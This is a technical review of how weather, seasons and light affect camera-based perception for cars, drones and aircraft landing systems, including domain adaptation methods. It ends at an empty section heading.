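RAF estimates how far each part of the image can be trusted and gives the camera less weight where the estimate is low. This removes nearly all of the harm from a covered lens and keeps most of the benefit of a clear one. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) train a network on all seven combinations of camera, lidar and radar to prepare it for blinded sensors. It reaches 87.2% on the same metric across all weather, compared with 77.5% for L4DR, which uses no camera.

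### Camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. One argument for using only cameras is that sensors which disagree can confuse a system. The 3D-LRF results partly support this argument, because adding one bad sensor lowered the score by 13 points. But the bad sensor was the camera, and a car without lidar or radar would have had no other sensor to rely on. Results from RAF and from Paek and Kong's network also indicate that training can largely solve the problem of conflicting sensors.

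The case for more sensors is strongest in weather where a camera-based model detects almost nothing. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares cameras and radar as input to a model that describes traffic scenes in words. With the camera, the model's F1 score for detecting objects was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and over 90% of the objects it described in those conditions weren't there. With radar, the score stayed above 0.44 in all weather. The training data contained none of the fog or light snow recordings, so part of the drop in the camera's scores may come from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

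K-Radar is arguably a harsh test for cameras. Snow and water covered the lens in many recordings, whereas wipers would keep the view clearer for a camera behind a windscreen. Scoring in three dimensions also favours sensors that measure distance directly. The recordings deliberately include a lot of bad weather, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary driver would need the extra sensors. In normal weather, the radar and camera network scores about 20 points below the lidar networks, so adding a second sensor to a camera isn't always enough to match lidar.

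## Seasonal change in foliage, snow cover and sun angle

A street may look very different in January than it did in July, even in a sharp, well-lit picture taken on a clear day. Leaves that hid road signs and house fronts in summer are gone, and snow may cover the lane edges and kerbs. The winter sun is also lower, so shadows are longer. At the latitude of Pittsburgh, a 10 m tree casts a noon shadow of about 3 m in June and 20 m in December.

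Foliage, snow cover and sun angle change over months, so a three-week test campaign in June can include rain, darkness and glare, but no bare trees or snow on the ground.

Most measurements of seasonal effects come from visual localisation, which estimates a camera's position and direction by matching its image to a map built from earlier images. Researchers in that field have driven the same routes repeatedly for a year, which detection and segmentation researchers have rarely done.

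### Leaves, snow and low sun on one route

Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, tested localisation on images recorded along an 8.5 km route through Pittsburgh. The map came from a sunny drive in April, when the trees were bare, and the 75,335 test images came from 11 other drives. One of the methods, Active Search, matches small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a window, to points in the map. It located 52.5% of the images without foliage to within 25 cm and 2°, but only 28.8% of those with full foliage and 25.1% of those with mixed foliage, which were recorded in late October and November.

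Toft and colleagues also give averages by type of light. Combining the two sets of averages with the number of images from each drive gives approximate scores for narrower groups:

| Foliage | Light | Drives | Located within 25 cm and 2° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | sunny | 3 | 27% |
| Full | cloudy or overcast | 2 | 32% |
| Mixed | cloudy or overcast | 2 | 33% |
| Mixed | low sun | 2 | 17% |
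| None, snow on the ground | low sun | 1 | 41% |
| None, no snow | low sun | 1 | 63% |

Foliage has the largest effect. In low sun without snow, the score is 63% with bare trees and 17% with mixed foliage. The sun's height can't explain the poor results in full leaf, because two of the three sunny drives took place in September, when the noon sun is about as high as in early April. Snow lowers the score by about 22 points, and low sun lowers it by about 16 points when the foliage is mixed. These differences are rough, since each compares groups of only one or two drives. The best drive also took place only a month before the one used for the map, so fewer other things had changed.

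The map showed trees without leaves, so the experiment measures a mismatch between map and image. A map made in July would probably match July images better and January images worse.

Rougher localisation depends much less on foliage. NetVLAD, a neural network that summarises the whole image and finds the most similar map image, came within 5 m and 10° of the true position and orientation for 82.0% of images without foliage and 80.1% with full foliage. But an error of 5 m could put a car in the wrong lane.

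Combining many images from a drive also helped. A version of Active Search that did this located 87% of the full-foliage images within 25 cm and 2°, but the researchers gave it the true distances and angles between the images. When they estimated these from the car's own cameras instead, errors built up too much for accurate localisation on this route.

### Cities, campuses and forests

Seasonal effects also depend on where the car drives. On the Pittsburgh route, Active Search located 55% of the images from urban areas to within 25 cm and 2°, but only 13% of those from parks. In Oxford, where building fronts fill most of the images, it came within 5 m and 10° for 96% of images on an overcast summer day, 94% on an overcast winter day and 94% in snow. The Oxford map dates from November, so summer foliage evidently had little effect there. In direct sun, the share fell to 69% because the sun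 overexposed some of the images.

Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues point out in *One year in a forest* (2026) that city maintenance also hides part of the seasonal change. Crews clear snow and leaves from the roads, and street lamps add light. To see what happens with less upkeep, the researchers drove a half-tonne robot for a year through a forest in Quebec, where more than a metre of snow can build up in open areas, and recorded 64 km of data.

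In one study, snow on the ground removed the visual detail closest to the camera. In summer, 56% of the distinctive points detected by ORB-SLAM3, a widely used localisation program, were in the lower half of the image. In winter the share was 1.8%, because untouched snow is flat and white. Nearby points are the most useful for judging how far a vehicle has moved. With another program, cuVSLAM, the median error in distance travelled reached 7.4% in winter, compared with at most 1.9% in summer. The loss was smaller on ploughed roads and in a rear-facing camera, which captured the robot's tracks.

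Boxan and colleagues then tested maps from June, October and January on drives from other dates. ORB-SLAM3 always lost its position within 100 m, and cuVSLAM never found its starting position. Both also failed when the map and the drive came from the same season, so season can't be the only cause, and the similarity between stretches of forest road may also contribute.

Lidar did better because it measures shapes, and the upper parts of the trees keep much the same shape all year. The best lidar method usually had an error below 2% of the distance travelled, even across seasons. But another lidar method had an error of 44.5% on a winter drive with a summer map, so lidar alone doesn't solve the problem.

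Newer learned methods can work across seasons in easier surroundings. *FlatVPR* (2026) uses features from a large pretrained network and trains on a single March recording from the University of Michigan's campus. In nine tests across different seasons, including in snow, it removed about 84% of the position error that built up when the robot only tracked its own movement. This comparison doesn't measure how much the change of season still reduces accuracy.

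Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) made the most useful newer recordings for cars, *Boreas*, by driving one route repeatedly for a year with a camera, a lidar and a radar. According to *PhyMo* (2026), the recordings cover 44 drives near Toronto, in conditions including sunshine, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) added 60 drives on nine routes in *Boreas Road Trip*. Many leading methods did much worse on the harder routes, which suggests that a good result over a full year on one road may not carry over to another.

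### Segmentation across seasons

Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, used the Pittsburgh drives to train a segmenter. Their method rests on the fact that a wall is still a wall when the leaves in front of it have fallen. It works as follows:

1. Software builds a 3D model of the surroundings from each drive.
2. It matches points from two drives if they lie in almost the same place. For a point 10 m from the camera, the two positions must be within 10 cm of each other.
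3. It finds the pixels that show each matched point in both images.
4. During training, the segmenter labels the image taken in easy conditions, and an extra penalty pushes it to give the matching pixels in the other image the same labels.

The method drops any match that the segmenter labels as a person or vehicle, because these move between drives. It therefore trains the segmenter on roads, buildings and ground, but not directly on recognising a cyclist in front of autumn leaves.

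The table gives the mIoU on 33 test images from Pittsburgh. Mapillary Vistas is a collection of 18,000 labelled street images from many places, seasons and types of weather.

| Training data | Cityscapes | Cityscapes and Vistas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Pittsburgh images | 31.2 | 77.4 |
| 66 roughly labelled Pittsburgh images added | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| Matched points also added | 79.3 | 85.9 |

Most of the jump from 31.2% to 73.6% is not a seasonal effect. The Pittsburgh cameras point 45° to the side and produce poorer images than the Cityscapes cameras, so the 66 labelled images also helped the network adjust to the camera. Adding the matched points raised the score by another 5.7 percentage points, or 3.1 when the training data already included Vistas. These gains are better evidence of a seasonal effect, because Larsson and colleagues noticed improvements mainly on ground covered by yellow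 leaves or snow. But they don't report scores by season, and with 33 images, a few snowy ones could shift the average considerably.

Matching the points and labelling the 66 images took about 32 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 28,200 hours to label Vistas. The method still gave a slightly higher score on this route than adding all of Vistas did.

Matching labels across seasons helps less where snow covers the object. *SnowyLane* (2025) provides lane-detection images with three levels of snow cover. At the lowest level the lane markings are visible, at the middle level snow partly covers those at the road's edge, and at the highest it hides all markings and the asphalt. Each level comes with and without roadside posts, so researchers can measure how much the posts help a network infer where the lane runs.

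Season can also affect a network that steers a car. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests such networks in a closed loop, where each steering decision changes the next camera image. Accuracy dropped by 9.6% from summer to autumn and by 15.2% from summer to spring, compared with 31% from day to night and 6.9% from dry weather to rain. From autumn to spring it dropped by 84.6%, a surprisingly large loss next to the other seasonal results that would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it. In any case, a small loss between two seasons doesn't reliably predict the loss between two others.

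### Isolating the effect of foliage

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of foliage on a detector or segmenter. The seasonal comparison Cordts and colleagues made with Cityscapes doesn't separate the effect of foliage from that of light, and the steering tests change the whole season at once.

Traffic signs would suit such an experiment because they stay in the same place all year. A team could drive one route several times when the trees are bare and several times when they are in full leaf, using the same camera and choosing overcast days without snow. It could also keep the sun's height the same by choosing dates such as 20 April and 22 August, when the sun follows almost the same path. Near Toronto, many trees are still bare on the first date and all are in full leaf on the second. Repeating the drives in each state would show how much the score varies from day to day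 for reasons other than foliage.

The team should then count the signs hidden by leaves separately from the visible signs that the detector misses. Suppose the route has 400 signs, and the detector finds 360 when the trees are bare but only 300 of those in summer. If leaves completely hide 45 of the 60 lost signs, better training could recover at most the other 15. To find the hidden 45, the car would need a map or a view from another angle. The team could also train one detector on leafless images and another on leafy ones, then test each in both conditions. This would show whether leafy streets are harder in themselves or just unfamiliar.

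### Matching summer and winter from the air

An aircraft without satellite navigation can find its position by matching a picture of the ground to a stored aerial image. A standard way to compare the two is normalised cross-correlation, which gives a score of 1 if their brightness rises and falls together, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is exactly opposite. Snow can reverse the brightness pattern. A dark field beside a pale road in summer may become a white field beside a dark, cleared road in winter, so the correct position gets a negative score.

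*Learning-Based Perception for Robotics in Suboptimal Data Landscapes* (Lee, 2024) describes a neural network that Lee developed with Anthony Fragoso and two other colleagues. The network turns every aerial image into a greyscale picture that should look the same in any season, then passes it to ordinary matching software.

The researchers trained the network on pairs of aligned images of the same ground, either with and without leaves or in summer and under snow. The same network processes both images, and software then compares small patches of the results. Training raises the correlation between patches from the same place and lowers it between patches from different places. Without the lowering, the network could remove all seasonal differences by making every image alike. Training doesn't require anyone to label trees or roads. The network converts the stored map before a flight and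 each camera image during it. Matching software then slides the converted image across the converted map to find the best fit.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated 36 km flight over hilly, wooded country in Connecticut. They created 200 camera views from summer aerial photographs and a terrain model, and matched them to a map that showed the trees without leaves. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true positions. In the rows marked "corrected", software had removed the distortions caused by hills and the aircraft's tilt, and the aircraft's height and heading were known exactly.

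| Images | Median error | 90% of errors below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary greyscale | 40 m | 233 m |
| Converted by the network | 14 m | 46 m |
| Ordinary greyscale, corrected | 16 m | 228 m |
| Converted by the network, corrected | 3 m | 7 m |

With random guesses, 90% of the errors were below 241 m, so ordinary matching at its worst was hardly better than guessing. Correcting the geometry barely helped in those cases, which means the change of season caused most of the large errors.

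The researchers also tried a matching method that needs no information about height or heading. It accepted only 11% of the images converted by the network, with a median error of 14 m and a maximum of 76 m. That gives about one position every 1.6 km, which may be enough if other instruments can track the aircraft's movement in between. The method accepted 53% of the ordinary greyscale images, but with a median error of 116 m, these positions are less useful for navigation than the fewer, more reliable ones from the converted images.

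The network also reduced the effect of deep mountain shadows, although the researchers hadn't selected the training images for that purpose. But it has to be trained on land similar to where it will be used. A version trained only on Connecticut did poorly in the Rocky Mountains, where there were no buildings to match.

The simulation was easier than a real flight in some ways. The air was clear, and the part of the map that the software searched always contained the aircraft's true position. Caltech's *Deep learning makes visual terrain-relative navigation more practical* lists fog, rain and snow as the next conditions to tackle.

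*Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) trained a method for drones using only satellite images from different times of year. The method beat six others in simulations with strong seasonal change and also worked on a real drone. *VISTA* (2025) compared drone flights along the same path in different seasons, and the existing methods it tested became much less accurate as the seasonal difference grew. Its own method divides the image into objects and matches their arrangement on the ground, which should change less over a year than their colour and texture.

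## Runway, traffic and ground detection from aircraft and drones

Besides matching the ground to a map, a camera on an aircraft can find the runway for a landing, other aircraft in time to avoid them, and things on the ground, such as vehicles below a drone or a clear place to land. The runway is the easiest of these to define, because it is a flat rectangle of known size in a known place. Its outline in the image is enough to work out where the aircraft is.

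### From an image to a position

The three-stage landing system that Bougacha and colleagues describe follows a design by the Swiss company Daedalean. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, explain the original in a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It works as follows:

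1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second, and a detector draws a box around the runway.
2. Software enlarges the box to three times its size, crops the image to it and resizes the result to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. Four networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, estimate the runway's outline. The system averages their answers and treats disagreement between them as extra uncertainty.
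4. A formula converts the outline into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.
5. A Kalman filter, which weighs each new estimate against a model of how the aircraft moves, smooths the results.

The formula needs the runway's real width from a database, because a single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away. In flight tests, a slightly wrong width in the database made the estimated distance and height too small. The estimated angle of descent was still correct, because distance and height were off by the same factor.

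The LARD datasets mark a runway by its four corners. Balduzzi and colleagues use networks that estimate features such as the angle between the runway's two sides. They chose not to rely on corners alone because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in height.

An example with the LARD 2.0 image format shows how large these errors can be. The images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, which corresponds to a focal length of 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels. A runway that is W metres wide and d metres away therefore has a width in the image of

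w = 887 × W / d

At 3 km, a 45 m wide runway is 13.3 pixels wide in the image. If the network places the two near corners one pixel too close together, the formula gives a distance of about 3,240 m, an error of 240 m. For small errors, the distance error per pixel is about d² / (887 × W), so it quadruples when the distance doubles.

Haze increases the pixel error because it makes edges fainter, and random noise shifts the apparent position of an edge roughly in inverse proportion to its contrast. The table assumes an error of 0.2 pixels in clear air, then adds haze with a visibility of 10 km using the fog equation t = exp(−βd).

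| Distance | Runway width in image | Contrast left in haze | Distance error, clear air | Distance error, haze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 17% | 180 m | 1,100 m |
| 3,000 m | 13.3 pixels | 41% | 45 m | 110 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 74% | 5 m | 7 m |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 92% | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

A driver would hardly notice this haze, since a car 50 m away keeps over 98% of its contrast, but the same haze multiplies a landing system's error by six at 6 km from the runway. The real increase could be smaller, because a network can use the whole length of the runway's edges, or larger, if hazy runways differ from its training images.

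Height estimates follow the same pattern. At 6 km out on a 3° descent, the aircraft is about 310 m up, and the two sides of the runway converge in the image at an angle of about 8°. An error of 1° in that angle changes the estimated height by 38 m. At 1 km the angle is 47°, and the same error changes the estimate by just over 1 m.

The Kalman filter can average out some of this error, but less than it could if the errors in each image were independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images, so a 90-second approach provides 540 images but only about 30 independent measurements. If haze makes the network misplace the runway in the same direction throughout the approach, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

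### Flight tests in glare and dusk

Daedalean demonstrated a prototype landing guidance system to the FAA in Florida on 31 March 2021, with the camera under the wing of a Cessna 182. Its stated limits were daylight with the sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility above 4 km and runway markings free of snow. Within those limits, it was meant to give guidance from 3.7 km to about 560 m before the runway threshold.

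The first flight took place around midday in clear weather with scattered clouds. On the first approach, guidance began at 3.5 km and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. On a runway that was not in the training data, two approaches went well. On two others the system detected several runways at once, including a parallel one, and gave no guidance.

The second flight began in the early evening. The sun caused severe glare on the first few approaches, but the system performed well. Its training data did not include that runway either. The pilots then flew repeated approaches to another runway as the light faded. Guidance began at 2.6 km on the first of these and at shorter distances later, but always beyond 1.85 km. On the last landing, in low light and well outside the stated limits, the system did not find the runway, although the FAA pilots could still see it.

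Part of that failure comes from the camera. It had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. A longer exposure might have extended the range, but with more motion blur.

The drop from 3.5 km at midday to 2.6 km in the evening may partly reflect training data rather than light, because the midday runway appeared in 25 training approaches and the evening runway in only two. The further decline during the evening is better evidence of the effect of light, because the runway stayed the same.

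The most worrying results are in the appendix. On two approaches of the evening flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway, and it gave wrong guidance on at least one of them. Balduzzi and colleagues had switched off the component that recognises unfamiliar images because it was unfinished, and they report that the later version easily rejects such a case. They don't establish whether the poor light caused the errors. At midday, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

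The summary lists 18 approaches, but the appendix shows 20. Both are too few to estimate an error rate in glare or at dusk, and there was no fog, rain or snow on either flight.

### Real recordings of bad weather

Balduzzi and colleagues had over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports, but images from one approach all show the same runway in the same weather. At 540 images per approach, 200,000 images would come from about 370 approaches. They estimate that a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, plus six weeks of work by 20 annotators. Collecting a million images of each of haze, rain, snow and dusk would take four times that effort, and the developer would also have to wait for those conditions and fly safely in them.

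The networks also need training data from new runways. In one set of results from partway through training, their median error in locating the threshold was 1 to 6 pixels on new approaches to familiar runways and 17 pixels on runways left out of training. A test in haze at an unfamiliar airport would therefore measure the combined effect of the airport and the haze, just as ACDC combines the effects of weather with those of Swiss roads.

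Public datasets contain far fewer real images. Ducoffe and colleagues took only 103 of the roughly 16,700 images in the first LARD dataset from videos of real landings, because labelling by hand is slow. *Machine Vision for Runway ID*, a set of slides on recognising runways in real video, includes some landing approaches in rain and fog, but it assumes full foliage and no snow cover, and it excludes flights at dawn and dusk.

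Automatic labelling could make more recordings usable, but it has trouble with some of the same conditions. *Runway vs. Taxiway* (2025) reports that an algorithm that labels taxiway lines well has serious difficulty on runways, partly because of shadows, tyre marks and varying surfaces.

In *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead used a flight simulator to create AIRLAD, a video dataset of landings at Atlanta's main airport in rain, fog and snow. Each condition has 6,340 frames at 30 frames per second, or about three and a half minutes of video. All the landings are at the same time of day, and the researchers note that the simulator's standard settings produce little variety in the weather.

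Pal and colleagues trained one network to remove the weather from the image and a detector to find the runway's centreline, numbers and other markings. They don't report the detector's accuracy separately for rain, fog and snow, so their results can't show how much each condition reduces its accuracy.

The detector's mAP at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 99% with upright images to 67% when the researchers rotated them by 5°, and to 6% at 15°. A correction step that first turns the image upright raised the 15° result to 46%. The detector had learned from upright runways, so training it on rotated images would probably avoid much of this loss. LARD 2.0 allows a roll of up to 30° in the part of the approach furthest from the runway. A weather test from the air has to keep the aircraft's attitude the same across conditions, or a few degrees of bank could affect accuracy more than the fog does.

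### Rendered runways

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images from five generators. Three of them, Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, are virtual globes, which drape satellite pictures over a model of the terrain. The other two, X-Plane and Flight Simulator, are flight simulators. The globes can show night scenes only to a limited extent and can't produce clouds or changing weather, so Bougacha and colleagues kept to optimal weather.

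The researchers store each camera position, with its date and time, in a file that the newer tools can all read. The two simulators could therefore render the same approach in clear air, under cloud, in haze and at night with nothing else changed, which is impossible with a real aircraft. Bougacha and colleagues plan to vary weather, light and season in this way.

Their tests also show why such images should be used with caution. They trained eleven copies of the same detector, five on images from one generator each, five on images from all but one, and one on images from all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio images did best on the other sources, probably because that tool combines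 satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings.

All of these images showed good weather. The X-Plane detector failed on images from other sources because it had learned how X-Plane draws a runway, and X-Plane is one of the two sources that can render weather. A detector trained on its fog could likewise learn how X-Plane draws fog. A high score on more X-Plane images would then be weak evidence that the detector works in real fog. Training on one simulator's weather and testing on the other's would be a stricter check and easy to run.

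Even that check wouldn't replace testing on real camera images, because all five sources may lack something that real images have. Balduzzi and colleagues compared errors on real and simulated images held back from training. The median error for the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on the real images and 0.8 on the simulated ones, and the gap was wider among the largest 5% of errors. The comparison is inexact because the two sets show different scenes and people labelled only the real images by hand. But developers still have good reason to treat scores on rendered images as optimistic.

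### Changing light after touchdown

After landing, an aircraft has to stay near the centre of the runway. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system for this. The system uses a small network, of a type often called TaxiNet, to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The training images come from X-Plane and show a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night.

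Paul and colleagues compare networks trained on one kind of light with a network trained on all four. The table gives the mean squared error for position and heading combined, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | In the afternoon | Under overcast | At night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
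| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained in one of the three kinds of daylight does nearly as well in the other two, but its error is 21 to 67 times higher at night. The network trained at night does almost as badly when tested by day, unlike the night specialist on ACDC, which performed much better on daytime images.

Image preprocessing may explain part of this. Software converts each image to greyscale, divides it into 128 blocks and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each block. The brightest pixels near the centreline are probably white paint by day, but at night they may be lamps, which stand in other places. Larger networks that receive full images could do much better.

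Training on all four kinds of light reduces the error at night to 15.7, compared with 21.6 for the night network. As on ACDC, the joint network also had about four times as many training images, so the variety of light may not be the reason. The error at night is still four to six times as large as by day. These errors are squared, so the typical error is roughly twice as large.

These results cover only light, since the images show no fog, rain or snow. They also come from one runway in one simulator, and the X-Plane results from LARD 2.0 suggest they may not carry over to a real runway.

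The hazard assessment in the same report classifies both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. The design has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. The flight computer must announce a failure if the three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. This protects against a dirty lens or a broken camera. But darkness affects all three cameras at once, and if the networks share their training data, they could all give the same wrong answer.

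Each network also has a filter that blocks images unlike those it was trained on. This is sensible during an approach, when the pilot can climb away and try again. But on the runway, if bad weather caused all three filters to block their images, the aircraft would lose all steering data, which the assessment also rates as catastrophic.

### Other aircraft and objects on the ground

An aircraft in flight has no fixed position in a database, and it can appear anywhere in the image. With the LARD 2.0 image format, a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan covers only about 3 pixels at 3 km. Haze with a visibility of 10 km leaves 41% of its contrast at that distance. Even in clean air, a white aircraft in front of a white cloud has little contrast.

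Balduzzi and colleagues liken their runway detector to Daedalean's system for detecting traffic. Both combine a detector with a tracker, which accepts an object only after several detections in a row. This keeps out false alarms but makes the system slow when the detector often misses. If the detector misses an object in a share p of the images and the tracker needs n detections in a row, the average wait is

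((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p images

With n = 5 and p = 5%, the wait is 5.8 images, or about one second at six images per second. If haze raises p to 30%, the wait grows to 2.7 seconds, and at 50% it reaches 10 seconds. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 60 metres per second each would close 120 m in one second and 1.2 km in ten. A detector that detects half of all aircraft in single images may therefore warn far too late. The formula assumes that misses are independent, but in real haze they probably occur in runs, which would lengthen the wait.

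According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025), Daedalean has continued its flight tests, trying traffic detection and landing guidance with the equipment maker Moog on a Bell OH58 helicopter. The system also picked out suitable landing zones by itself and navigated by features on the ground instead of GPS. A demonstration like this shows that the functions work in flight, but measuring how often they fail takes many flights in different weather.

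A drone's camera views the ground from a much shorter range, but haze affects its images unevenly. Suppose a drone flies at 100 m in mist with 1 km visibility. A car directly below keeps 74% of its contrast and, with the same image format, is 40 pixels long. A car seen at 15° below the horizon is 386 m away, keeps 31% of its contrast and is at most 10 pixels long. The most distant objects are therefore both the smallest and the faintest, and an average score can hide a detector's failure to find them, as it can with distant pedestrians on a road.

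The artificial-fog test on detecting drones can't show how steeply accuracy falls when a drone's camera looks down at cars, so that has to be measured separately. The drones in that test had the sky as a background, whereas cars seen from above appear against roads, roofs and trees, which also lose contrast in haze and may be similar in colour to the cars.

### Easier and harder than driving

A runway detector has to find only one kind of object, with standardised markings and a roughly known location. A car has to deal with cyclists, prams and fallen branches, none of which appear in a database. But a car rarely needs to see more than a few hundred metres ahead, while a landing system needs to see several kilometres, far enough for even thin haze to affect detection.

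Aviation also has clearer visibility limits than driving, which has no minimum below which everyone must stop. Instrument landing procedures have published minimum visibilities, and the pilot must see the runway before descending below a set height. A developer can therefore test a detector at the lowest visibility the rules allow.

A visibility limit is only useful together with a distance limit. Daedalean's prototype was meant to work in visibility as low as just over 4 km and at distances of up to 3.7 km. At both limits, the runway would have only about 6% of its contrast left. The Florida flights didn't test anything close to that combination, so they can't show whether the system works at its full stated range in all of its stated weather.

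When cloud or fog hides the runway, pilots can switch to instruments, as Military Aerospace's *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway* describes. A car in fog has no comparable independent source for the positions of other vehicles, though radar supplies some of that information. A camera-based landing system can therefore return no estimate more often than a driving system can, if instruments are available.

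Mobility Engineering's *"Eyes" for the Autopilot* notes that automatic landings are standard for commercial aircraft at major airports but usually not at smaller ones. It describes a system that researchers built to work without equipment on the ground, with an infrared camera added for poor visibility. Airbus's Auto'Mate project explored lidar and precise positioning alongside cameras, according to Military Aerospace's *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*. A camera-based system would be most useful at airports without ground equipment, where a pilot who loses sight of the runway in haze may have to divert.

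## Domain adaptation with unlabelled images of the target condition

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 108,000 images in an hour of rain, but labelling one image for ACDC took 3.3 hours on average. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is meant to avoid that work. It trains a network on labelled images from the source domain, usually Cityscapes, and unlabelled images from the target domain, such as the ACDC training images without their labels. Most results for weather concern road segmentation.

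### Making the features alike

Adversarial feature alignment trains two networks against each other. The first is the segmenter, which turns an image into features (internal numbers that describe its content) and then into labels. The second, the discriminator, receives the features or the predicted labels and guesses which domain the image came from. A training step works as follows:

1. The segmenter labels a Cityscapes image, and the optimiser reduces its errors against the correct labels.
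2. The segmenter processes an unlabelled foggy image, and the optimiser adjusts it so that the discriminator is more likely to take the result for a clear-weather one.
3. The discriminator trains on both results, this time with the true domains, and gets better at telling them apart.

If this succeeds, the features look the same in fog and clear weather, so the layers that assign labels should work in both.

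But the discriminator only compares the two domains overall. If the features of a dark sky come to match those of a building in daylight, the domains look alike even though the labels are wrong. Something like this may have happened to ADVENT, an adversarial method that Sakaridis and colleagues tested on ACDC. It lowered the network's IoU from 44.2% to 18.3% for sky and from 33.0% to 17.4% for traffic lights. Alignment also works badly under label shift. If cyclists are common in the source images and rare in the snowy ones, matching the two domains pushes some other object's features towards those of cyclists.

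### Changing the look of the labelled images

FDA, short for Fourier domain adaptation, changes the training images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The broadest waves, or lowest frequencies, carry overall brightness, colour and gradual shading, and the finer ones carry edges and texture. FDA takes a labelled clear image x and an unlabelled adverse image z, and proceeds in four steps:

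1. It transforms both images into amplitudes A and phases P.
2. It replaces the lowest-frequency amplitudes of the clear image with those of the adverse one.
3. It keeps the clear image's phases and its other amplitudes, and transforms the result back into an image.
4. It trains the segmenter on this image with the clear image's labels.

In symbols, with M equal to 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest, the new image is

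x′ = F⁻¹( M·A(z) + (1 − M)·A(x), P(x) )

The edges stay where they were, so the labels still fit. But the swap affects the whole image, so it can't hide distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does. It also can't add headlight reflections on a wet road. FDA also includes some self-training, so its scores don't measure the effect of the swap alone.

### Learning from a teacher's labels

In self-training, a network produces its own labels for the target images, called pseudo-labels, and then learns from them. Current methods use two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The optimiser trains the student on labelled source images and on target images with the teacher's pseudo-labels. After each step, the teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

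φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, set α to 0.999, following earlier methods. The teacher is then an average of the student over roughly the last thousand steps, so a few bad steps barely change its labels.

Many of those labels are wrong at first, so the methods give them less weight. For each target image, the weight w is the share of pixels on which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold τ:

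w = (pixels with highest probability above τ) / (all pixels)

The student then minimises its error on the source image plus w times its error on the target image, where w is the fraction of target pixels about which the teacher is confident. If the teacher is confident about 80% of the pixels in a foggy image and 40% in a night image, the pseudo-labels count 80% as much as human labels for the foggy image and 40% as much for the night image.

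Because w is a single number for the whole image, it doesn't give doubtful pixels less weight than the others. If the teacher labels a black sky as building, that mistake has the same weight as the correct labels on the road below it.

The student often trains on mixed images, made by pasting objects from a labelled clear image onto an adverse one. The pasted objects come with correct labels, but Li and colleagues point out that the mixing can put a car in the sky.

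Three methods that build on this recipe appear in most later comparisons. DAFormer combines a transformer network with training strategies meant to stop it from overfitting to the source images. *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (2023) explains that, depending on the random order of the images, the network learned rare classes, such as buses, late or not at all, and the teacher then reinforced the bias towards common classes. DAFormer therefore shows images with rare classes more often. If a class covers a share f of all labelled pixels, its sampling probability is proportional to exp((1 − f)/T), where T controls how strongly the method favours rare classes. With T = 0.1, a class that covers 0.5% of the pixels is sampled about 19 times as often as one that covers 30%. DAFormer also penalises the network if its features for objects drift far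 from those it had after pretraining on everyday photographs.

HRDA adds high-resolution input. It processes a large part of the image at half resolution, which shows the layout of the street, and a smaller part at full resolution, which shows distant pedestrians and poles. The network learns which of the two to rely on at each point. *HRDA* (2022) reports gains of at least 2.4 points when added to three other adaptation methods, though the tests covered adaptation from computer-generated to real streets.

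MIC hides random patches of the target image from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's labels for the complete image. The student has to infer the hidden parts from their surroundings, which should also help when fog or darkness obscures parts of a scene.

### Using a clear view of the same place

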